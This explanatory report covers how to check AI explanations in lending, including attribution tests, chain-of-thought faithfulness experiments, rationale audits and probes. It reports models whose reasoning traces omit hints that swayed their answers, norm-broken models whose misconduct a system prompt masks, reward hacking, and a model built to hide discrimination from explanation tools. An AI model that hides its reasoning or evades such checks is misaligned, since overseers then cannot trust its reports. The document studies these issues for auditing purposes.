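Developers can train models to predict their own behaviour better. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their response. Training substantially improved the models' predictions, to about the level of an outside model that had read only the conversation. However, a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so they found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

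They also point out that anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters in the code. An organisation that uses a language model for decisions should treat its counterfactuals as suggestions and test each one by making the edit and running the model several times, because the output can vary.

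### What the lender can put in the letter

The lender could make several statements to the refused applicant, and they need different support:

| Statement | What the lender needs | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|
| "On 3 March, we would have approved your application if your debt had been low and nothing else had been different." | A run of the model version that made the decision | Indefinitely |
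| "If you applied today with low debt and a high income, we would approve you." | A run of the current model | Until the next update |
| "Low debt and a high income will probably still be enough in six months." | Tests of earlier advice against later models | While updates resemble those tested |
| "If you apply by 3 September with low debt and a high income, we will approve you." | A commitment from the lender | Until 3 September |

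The first statement is the safest, and it is similar to the explanation that the EU Court of Justice suggested could be enough. It stays true after the model is updated because it describes a past decision. To make it, the lender must generate the counterfactual at the time of the decision or keep a copy of the model. The lender should not add that low debt was the only thing that mattered, and in the US it must still check that the counterfactual has not left out a principal reason for the refusal.

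For the third statement, the lender could repeat Rawal and colleagues' test on its own records by running last year's advice through this year's model. This would show whether the advice still works after the model is updated, but not whether applicants can follow it without their income falling.

No test of the model can guarantee the fourth statement. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could keep the original model for that person's next application, or agree by contract to give the better outcome if the person meets the stated conditions in time. A lender that made such an agreement would have to honour it even if its new model rated the applicant a bad risk, so it should decide how many such loans it can afford before sending the letters.

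## How can an explanation be checked against the model?

Feature attributions are harder to check than counterfactuals, because nobody has a list of the correct attributions for a complex model. A team can instead work out how the model's output should change if the explanation is right, then see whether it does.

### Comparing two methods

The easiest check is to explain the same output with another method and compare the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree about which features mattered most, in what order or in which direction.

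The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on eight models. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and a related method ranked single pixels with almost no correlation (0.001).

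Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Later work suggests that many of these conflicts are not real contradictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, points out that methods with different baselines calculate different quantities, as the refused applicant's attributions showed, so they need not agree. The survey recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, score the same features, and use the same baseline and treatment of missing features. The team should then rerun both with more samples. Only a difference that remains counts as a disagreement.

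Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that their explanations match the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can control the amount of disagreement when they train a model, so a supplier could train a model on which the methods agree. Two methods can also agree because they share a fault.

### Removing the cited inputs, or keeping only those

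A *removal test* takes away the inputs that an explanation cites and measures how far the model's support for its output falls. Researchers call the result *comprehensiveness*. A large fall means that the output depended on those inputs. A *keep-only test* takes away everything else, and the explanation passes if the support hardly falls, which means that the cited inputs were enough. Researchers call this *sufficiency*. In symbols:

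removal score = s(x) − s(x without the cited inputs)

keep-only score = s(x) − s(only the cited inputs)

Here s(x) measures the model's support for the output, such as the probability it assigns to a refusal. A good explanation has a high removal score and a low keep-only score.

A loan application cannot omit debt, so the lender has to replace it with a reference value. Suppose an applicant with a high income and high debt is refused, and the letter gives debt as the reason. The reference is an approved applicant with a high income and low debt. Replacing the debt raises the score from 30 to 60 and reverses the refusal. Keeping the debt and replacing the income leaves the score at 30, so the letter passes both tests.

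Now suppose an applicant with a low income and high debt gets the same letter. Replacing the debt raises the score only from 20 to 30, so the refusal stands and the letter fails the removal test. It still passes the keep-only test, because high debt is enough for a refusal even with a high income. A letter that gave only income as the reason would get the same two results. The original letter fails the removal test because the low income was also enough for a refusal, not because debt was a false reason, so it should probably mention both.

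*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to the language model GPT-4o. The model read short strings of codes describing messages on an industrial network, labelled each message normal or critical, and copied out the codes it gave as evidence. Keeping only those codes preserved the label in 95.64% of cases, and removing them changed it in 73.15%.

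The second figure is an average of two very different results. Removing the evidence changed 95.27% of the critical labels but only 44.19% of the normal ones, possibly because a message with nothing suspicious in it still looks normal without a few of its codes. A team that copies this design should report each kind of output separately and repeat the tests on codes chosen at random. If keeping three random codes preserved the label 90% of the time, 95.64% would be only a small improvement over random selection.

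### Tests that favour different explanations

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the removal and keep-only tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Either can also conflict with *infidelity*, which measures how well attributions predict the effects of many random changes to the input:

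infidelity = average of (predicted change in output − actual change in output)²

Their example of a credit refusal shows how such conflicts arise. An applicant's missed payments raise a risk score by 3, and recent credit applications raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise it by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Shapley's rule assigns 2 points to each, so a letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter.

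Applying the two tests to two possible letters gives:

| Reasons in the letter | Fall in risk when they are replaced | Added risk when only they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments and heavy credit use | 7 | 3 |

The letter that mentions credit use does better on the removal test, and the other letter does better on the keep-only test. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation claims and what it is for. If the letter is meant to help applicants find errors worth correcting, that is a reason to use the removal test. For US refusal letters, they find good grounds for using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but conclude that the rules do not settle how to rank factors that interact. A lender should choose its test before seeing the results and write down why.

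Benchmark results can also depend on the measure used. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compared two methods on about 1,480 cases. One method scored better when inputs were added back in order of importance, while the other scored better on two measures of overlap with regions that people had marked. Deleting inputs in order of importance detected no difference. The overlap measures are the least relevant here, because their scores reflect how plausible an explanation looks to people as well as how faithful it is to the model. For example, a model may rely on the background of a picture while people mark the object.

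### What should replace a removed input?

Removing inputs can produce data unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output then changes, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the missing information.

Researchers have studied this most closely with *saliency maps*, which colour the parts of an image according to their attributions. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier by deleting pixels in the order of importance each method gave them. The ranking of the methods changed with what filled the gaps, for instance black, the average colour or random noise. They also proved that this can happen with a simple linear model, where integrated gradients is among the best methods if the filler is zero, and plain gradients are among the best if the test adds random noise. A supplier could therefore choose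 a filler that makes its own method score well.

The reverse test, which starts with only filler and adds the important pixels back, gave more stable rankings. But 80% of the methods' scores came from images that were very unlike real ones. None of the standard fillers removed the information while keeping the image natural. Picard and colleagues designed a filler tailored to the model, and it did better on this trade-off.

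Retraining avoids the unfamiliar inputs. In a procedure called *remove and retrain*, a team hides the top-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model and compares its loss of accuracy with the loss from hiding random features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers this one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of computation. The procedure also tests a new model instead of the one in use and, like permutation importance, can make a feature look unimportant if another carries the same information.

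Another solution is to train the model to handle changes to its input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts attributions as faithful only if the developers trained the model for this and the attributions predict the effects of such changes. A developer can train a model this way, but a bank that buys a finished model usually cannot.

Even a convincing result on outputs gives little evidence about the model's intermediate steps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes attributions that seem faithful when judged by outputs, although the network processes an altered image differently inside from the way it processes the original.

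### Attention weights and the direction of influence

Many models use *attention*, a calculation that sets how much weight each part of the input gets in the next step. Developers often display these weights as a heat map over the text or picture. The model does use these weights, but they are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word supported the output or counted against it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a check for direction. They removed the input with the largest score and watched the model's confidence in its answer. If the score was positive but confidence rose, they counted a violation. The Burden of Proof summarises the violation rates for raw attention weights as 28–48%. The averages in the paper itself allow a comparison with random scores:

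| Source of the scores | Violations in older attention models | Violations in transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Best combination of attention and gradients | 6.9% | 21.2% |

In *transformers*, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, raw attention weights were barely better than random numbers at indicating direction. The Burden of Proof adds that combining attention with gradients reduces violations to single digits, but only in the older models. Both transformers in the study answered questions about pictures and are now old, so the figures are not error rates for current language models.

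Attributions still do poorly on direction in newer tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients. The attributions correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) but had no detectable correlation with their direction. A team that checks only whether the cited inputs matter could miss this fault.

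### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights (its parameters) with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and generated new explanations for the same images at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the correct answers in the training data, trained a new network until it had memorised the shuffled answers, and compared its explanations with the original network's.

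Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A doctor might find such a map convincing when it is laid over a scan, because it would follow the outline of the organ, but it would not show what the model had learned about disease.

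The study also gives a reason not to judge the results by eye. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, but when positive and negative scores were kept apart, the correlation with the original explanation fell to about zero almost immediately.

Later researchers refined these conclusions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every tested method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised only the last layer and found that the new explanations had a correlation with the originals of 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for removing one input at a time. It is not obvious how low the correlation should be. *Shortcomings of Top-Down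 Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that a method can fail because of the choice of task, or because the testers ignored the signs of the scores. A team should therefore repeat a failed test with signed scores and on a second task before rejecting the method.

An explanation method passes the randomization test if it produces different explanations for the trained network and a random one. Passing proves little about whether the explanations are correct, because a method that got the sign of every attribution wrong would still pass.

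A lender whose model consists of decision trees has no layers to randomise, but it can shuffle the records of who repaid and retrain. A buyer that can only submit applications to a supplier's model cannot run either test and has to ask the supplier for the results.

### Repeating the explanation

A team can measure how much random sampling affects a LIME or SHAP explanation by repeating it with new random seeds (the numbers that determine the random draws) while keeping the model, case and baseline fixed. If the main reason for a refusal changes in 3 of 20 runs, the team needs more samples or has to accept that two reasons are nearly tied. This variation comes from the sampling and is not evidence about the model. Exact methods don't use random sampling, so they pass this test automatically.

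A separate test changes the input slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

instability at x = max over nearby x′ of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here E(x) is the explanation for input x, and the bars denote distance. Common methods scored poorly on this measure. It has no fixed pass mark, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it to compare methods.

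Later work showed that instability in explanations can come from the model itself. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that starts by splitting cases on one feature. An input with a value of 2.99 goes down one branch and an input with 3.01 goes down the other, where the tree may use completely different features. A faithful explanation has to change abruptly between them. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) likewise shows that smoother models tend to have more stable explanations. If a lender finds that a £10 difference in income changes the reasons in a letter, it should first check whether the model itself treats the two applicants differently.

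Stable explanations can also be wrong. A program that gave a short credit history as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared methods on simple models whose correct attributions the researchers could calculate. LIME was the least stable method but the most accurate on two measures. The Burden of Proof nevertheless argues that an organisation should not base a claim on an explanation unless it can show that the explanation is stable under realistic variation. That is reasonable as long as the organisation takes account of abrupt changes in the model.

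### Planting a known rule

A team can build a test model for which it knows what a correct explanation should show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how to do this for text. The team inserts a marker word into the training data so that it predicts the answer, trains a model, and confirms that the model uses the marker. It then checks whether the explanation method ranks the marker near the top. Without the confirmation step, a low rank might be correct, because the model might never have learned to use the marker.

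The lender could add an invented "campaign code" to a copy of its records and make one code coincide with default. It could also add a second invented field but keep it out of the model. A good method should give the campaign code a high score. If the lender wants to know which inputs the formula uses, the unused field should score zero. Conditional SHAP could give it a nonzero score if it is correlated with a real field, as happened with applicants' sex.

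Success shows that the method can find that kind of rule in that kind of model. One marker word is much easier to find than an interaction among four features, so the planted rule should resemble the fault the team is worried about. The test also does not protect against a dishonest developer. The survey describes an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but shows no bias on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so its explanations look harmless.

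### A minimum set of checks

The lender should start by recording the model version, the output it is explaining, the baseline, the treatment of missing features, the number of samples and the random seeds. Otherwise nobody can repeat the tests. A reasonable minimum would then be:

| Check | When to run it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a rule and an unused field | Before adopting a method for a type of model | The method finds the rule and gives the unused field the score the team expected |
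| Randomise the weights or shuffle the outcomes | Before adopting a method for a type of model | The signed explanations change substantially |
| Repeat with new seeds and small input changes | For each model version | The main reasons stay the same, or the model's own behaviour accounts for the change |
| Replace the cited inputs, then keep only those | For each model version, on real cases that include some near the threshold | The cited inputs do clearly better than random ones, and their effects have the stated direction |

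The last check matters most because it alone compares the explanations people receive with the model that made the decisions. The other checks can expose a bad method but cannot show that any particular letter is right.

Suppose the lender draws 300 refusals at random and, for the factors named in each letter, substitutes the values of an applicant who only just passed. If every refusal becomes an approval, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of that model version's refusals would fail the same test. This would support a claim that the factors in its letters affected the decisions, but not that the letters include every principal reason or describe the model's internal steps, or that the decisions were fair.

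The claim also covers only the version of the model that was checked. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models that agree in their predictions can have different attributions, so the lender has to repeat the checks on a new version even if it makes all the same decisions.

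## Do a language model's stated reasons explain its answer?

Suppose the imaginary lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and the broker's notes, then recommends approval or refusal. The lender no longer has a score to divide among features, but the model can write a fluent paragraph of reasons for every refusal, which a loan officer could paste into a letter. Whether these are the model's real reasons depends partly on when the model wrote them.

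### Before the answer or after it

If the model writes "Refuse" and then gives reasons, those reasons are a rationale, and they cannot have influenced a recommendation the model had already written. They may still be right, but Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour, so the rationale deserves no more trust than an outsider's guess.

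A reasoning trace, also called a *chain of thought* (CoT), comes before the answer and can influence it, because each new token depends on the text already written. If the trace shows that repayments would take 52% of the applicant's income, the model can use that figure in its recommendation. But the model's internal calculation may already favour refusal before the trace begins, and the trace may then only supply an argument for it.

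Many commercial products show users only a summary of the trace. The summary can leave out an important step, and a user who cannot see the full trace cannot tell. An organisation that plans to use traces as evidence should check whether its contract gives it access to the full trace.

### Adding a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether its stated reasons mention the hint.

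Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

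The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of the simple hypothesis that the question produces the trace and the trace produces the answer. If a pattern in the prompt changes the answers but never appears in the traces, it must be influencing the answers in some other way.

By 2025, developers were training *reasoning models* to write long traces before answering. That year, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had swayed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

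Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The text hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer, swayed the models in 10,276 cases. A separate language model judged that the trace acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which searched the traces for telltale phrases and used a panel of language models only when it found none, put the overall figure at 82.6%.

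| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
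| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The phrase search accepted any mention of it, while the single judge had to decide whether the trace depended on it. A trace that mentions the professor's view and then presents a supposedly independent argument for the same answer could pass the phrase search but be rejected by the judge. The judge's stricter standard is more relevant to a refusal letter, because a letter can mention a factor without giving it as the reason.

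Results for the same model also vary widely between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study, 59% in another that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference between the 39% and 74.8% figures. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a supplier's faithfulness rate without a description of the hints and the judge.

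These rates cover only the answers that a hint swayed. In Young's experiment, hints swayed DeepSeek-R1 about 41% of the time, and its traces did not acknowledge the hint in a quarter of those cases, or about a tenth of all hinted questions. Acknowledgment could be rarer for helpful hints. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The models Young tested date from early 2026 or before, so the rates may not apply to today's leading models.

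The hint is much more likely to appear in the trace than in the answer that a user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for references to the hint in 10,506 swayed cases:

| Where the text referred to the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A loan officer who saw only the final answers would have found a reference to the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88% for an auditor who had the traces. This difference is a good reason to keep the traces, although the search counted words and so does not establish that the traces described the hint's influence correctly.

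### Cutting or altering the trace

A hint experiment can reveal that a trace omitted something, but not whether the model used what the trace contains. To test that, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the wording, then checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone deletes or falsifies a step, it probably did not need that step.

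The effect varied greatly from task to task. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is removed. The effect also varied with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that a 13-billion-parameter model scored higher on Lanham and colleagues' measure than both smaller and larger models in the same family. One plausible reason is that small models gain little from writing out steps, while large ones can solve many of the same problems without them. The measure would then partly reflect how hard the task is for the model.

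Sometimes even an unedited trace contains evidence that it does not fully describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have found the correct value some other way.

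The lender could change "debt is high" to "debt is low" in a trace and let the model continue. If the recommendation switches to approval, the model used that statement, but there may be other influences that the trace never mentioned. If the recommendation stays the same, the statement may have been irrelevant, or the model may have read the debt again in the application itself. Barez and colleagues add that an edited trace can be so unlike the model's usual text that the model's response becomes unreliable. Removal tests on other inputs have the same problem.

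### Are reasoning traces explanations?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. For a trace to be faithful, they say, its steps must be sound reasoning, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. In hint experiments, some traces omit a relevant cause, and in deletion experiments, some answers don't depend on the steps.

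They expect the problem to persist because a transformer processes information along many paths at once, and several may lead to the same answer. A trace is a single sequence of text, so it can describe at most some of these paths. They accept that this evidence comes mostly from smaller models.

They are partly concerned with how people use traces. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods treated the trace as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. They want separate evidence before anyone treats a trace as an account of how the model works, but they do not want people to stop using traces, which help users follow and check an argument.

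Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what a large network computes. In some of the models they tested, over half the traces that failed the hint test passed another test of faithfulness. They also found that a hint can affect an answer through a trace that never mentions it, for instance by changing which facts the trace discusses, in which case the written steps do contribute to the answer.

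This is a fair criticism of the hint test as a measure of whether traces matter, but it doesn't help the lender much. Suppose the broker's notes say that the branch manager has doubts about an applicant, and this leads the model to write a trace that focuses on a late payment from four years ago. The late payment did contribute to the refusal, but a letter that gave it as the only reason would omit the manager's doubts, which prompted the model to look for a problem. If those doubts were a principal reason for the refusal, the incomplete letter would break Regulation B just as an incorrect one would.

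METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a different reply, comparing the trace to a scratchpad. A model doesn't need to write down what it can work out at once, but if a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, those steps have to appear somewhere. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this by giving models mathematics problems with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation that the model could not do without writing. The models had previously failed each problem in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue.

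METR collected 21,272 runs in which using the clue required written steps. Only three had traces that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This result is much better than those of the hint experiments, but METR used a looser standard. In one of its invented examples, a trace attributes the numbers to a dream and then correctly does the calculation from the clue. The trace passes because it shows the steps, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

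METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. Even at these rates, a reviewer could face many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 decisions depended on an improper clue, the detector would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 of the others. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made their traces more explicit about using them. The models tested are also now old.

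The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they address different questions. Barez and colleagues ask whether a trace reveals everything that influenced an answer, and there is strong evidence that it often does not. METR tested whether complicated reasoning leaves signs that a reader can find, and found that it nearly always did on the tasks METR used.

The lender's use falls between them. Combining 40 pages of bank statements into an affordability calculation probably requires written steps, so a trace is useful evidence of how the model got its figure. But a model can react to a manager's remark or an applicant's name without writing anything down. A supervisor would worry most about these influences, and METR's result is least reassuring about them.

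The range of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning also changes as models improve. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that adding meaningless filler text made many leading models more accurate, so they can do some useful calculation that leaves no readable steps. An organisation that relies on a task being too hard for a model to do without written reasoning should retest that assumption whenever it changes models.

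### Rationales as statements that someone must answer for

A rationale might be worth auditing even if nobody can show that it is faithful. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) treat accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can question it and pass judgement. The forum judges the account it receives, because it cannot observe the actor's thoughts. They propose treating an AI system as a *proxy actor* and its rationales as testimony, without regarding the system as a person. They argue that even an after-the-fact rationale reveals which norms the system prioritises.

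Their experiment gives this idea some support. They fine-tuned three small models on examples that either followed or broke norms of fairness. Each model then faced dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that an unqualified person had got a job through favouritism, and had to choose an action and justify it. Two people classified a sample of the rationales without knowing which version of the model had written them. The original Llama model cited rules in 40% of its rationales and moral principles in another 40%. After the norm-breaking training, 85% of its rationales appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Without the rationales, an auditor could have mistaken the decision to conceal something for ordinary discretion.

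Changing the instructions removed that signal. With a *system prompt* (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that stressed honesty and fairness, all three versions of Llama cited moral principles in 100% of their rationales. An auditor who read only those rationales could not have identified the version trained to break norms. The opposite instruction made the original model appeal to self-interest 85% of the time. Rationales are therefore hard to interpret without a record of the system prompt and model version that produced them.

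In the same experiment, two language models judged whether the action followed from the stated rule, which is the most obvious audit check. Their agreement was weak, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much better (0.75) on whether a response was correct by the reference norm. An organisation that plans to automate the check of action against rule should first find out whether two reviewers would reach the same verdict.

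The comparison with testimony has a more basic weakness. A loan officer who gives a false reason can lose their job and be questioned about it in court a year later, whereas a language model faces no such consequences and may write different reasons if asked again next week. Nguyen and colleagues accept that responsibility lies with the people who choose the training data, adjust the model and configure it for use. In lending, this means the lender adopts each rationale as its own statement and is prepared to defend it.

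An auditor can test such a statement without access to the model's workings. Suppose the lender wrote in its letter that it refused the loan because repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income. The auditor can check the percentage against the file and the limit against the lender's policy, then look for other applicants above 40%. If the lender approved 30 of them, the stated reason does not account for the refusal, and the lender has to explain why it treated this applicant differently.

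The accountability argument therefore works for a limited purpose. A rationale that passes these checks is evidence that the lender had a defensible reason for the refusal and applied it consistently. It does not establish that the model acted on that reason, so the lender cannot meet its duty under Regulation B by finding a good reason afterwards.

### Requiring quotations and testing them

An organisation can make a rationale easier to test by requiring the model to quote its evidence. Kong and colleagues did this in their study of industrial network messages. GPT-4o first labelled each message, then quoted its evidence in response to a second request. It could no longer change the label, so the record was an after-the-fact rationale.

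Every quotation matched the original message exactly. That rules out invented evidence, but the model could have copied codes that played no part in the label. The removal test checked for this by deleting the codes, which changed nearly all of the critical labels but fewer than half of the normal ones. GPT-4o also suggested a single edit that should reverse the label, but this worked only 23.43% of the time. The model was much better at picking out relevant evidence than at predicting what would change its answer. Kong and colleagues describe the records as audit signals rather than full explanations.

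The design suits the lender because it is useful whether or not the model can accurately report what influenced its recommendation. The lender could require the model to support each reason with a quotation from the application or the broker's notes, then delete the quoted passage and rerun the application several times. If the recommendation does not change, a loan officer should review the case before a letter goes out. If it does change, the passage affected the recommendation, although other passages may have too.

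The lender can run its own hint experiment to look for influences that the model's traces don't mention. Suppose it takes 500 applications that the model consistently recommends approving, adds a line to the notes about the branch manager's doubts, and finds that 60 recommendations change to refusal. If 45 of those 60 traces give the manager's doubts as a reason, the lender can claim that the traces disclosed this influence in 75% of the cases where it changed the recommendation. It would have to test other influences, such as an applicant's name, separately. The more urgent finding is that one remark reversed 60 recommendations, which the lender can establish by counting them, without relying on the model's stated reasons.

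## What can be learned from inside the model?

In the lender's hint experiment, the manager's doubts reversed 60 recommendations, but 15 of the traces did not give those doubts as a reason. To find out how the model reached those 15 recommendations, the lender would have to examine the calculation itself. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Researchers have several ways of reading them.

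Such methods are becoming more important because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in the trace. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

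Reading activations can reveal what information the model holds at some point in its calculation. To find out whether that information affects the output, researchers have to change the activations and see whether it changes too.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Suppose the lender runs its own copy of the model and wants a probe for applicants' sex. It would:

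1. Label a few thousand past applications by sex.
2. Run each application through the model and save the activations from one layer.
3. Train the classifier on most of the saved activations.
4. Test it on the rest.

The usual choice is a linear probe:

probability = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The weights also define a direction in which moving h raises the probability.

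If the probe is right 95% of the time, the activations contain information about the applicant's sex. That information could come from a first name on the application, and the recommendation may not depend on the applicant's sex. To test whether it does, the lender could remove the part of each activation that lies along w and let the model finish. If this changes 40 of 500 recommendations, while removing random directions changes about 5, the lender has good evidence that something along w affects the recommendations. If nothing changes, the model may still use the applicant's sex, because it may store the same information elsewhere or in another form.

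The comparison with random directions matters because these methods can find meaningless patterns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes, feature attributions and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to an example of the same problem in neuroscience, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and standard analyses found apparent responses to the people's emotions.

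A probe that only raises an alarm has to detect the problem reliably, but it doesn't have to identify the cause. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that its probes can detect models cheating on tasks as it happens. Probes also take little compute to run. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), combining them with other classifiers can greatly reduce the cost of monitoring for misuse and also reduce errors.

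### Sparse autoencoders

To build a probe, researchers must know what they are looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, and then describes each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each a is the strength of that direction in the activation. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding h accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers call the directions features, but they are patterns inside the model, not inputs such as income and debt. A person or another language model labels an internal feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

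Such labels can mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to find two internal features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the question asked for green's code, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

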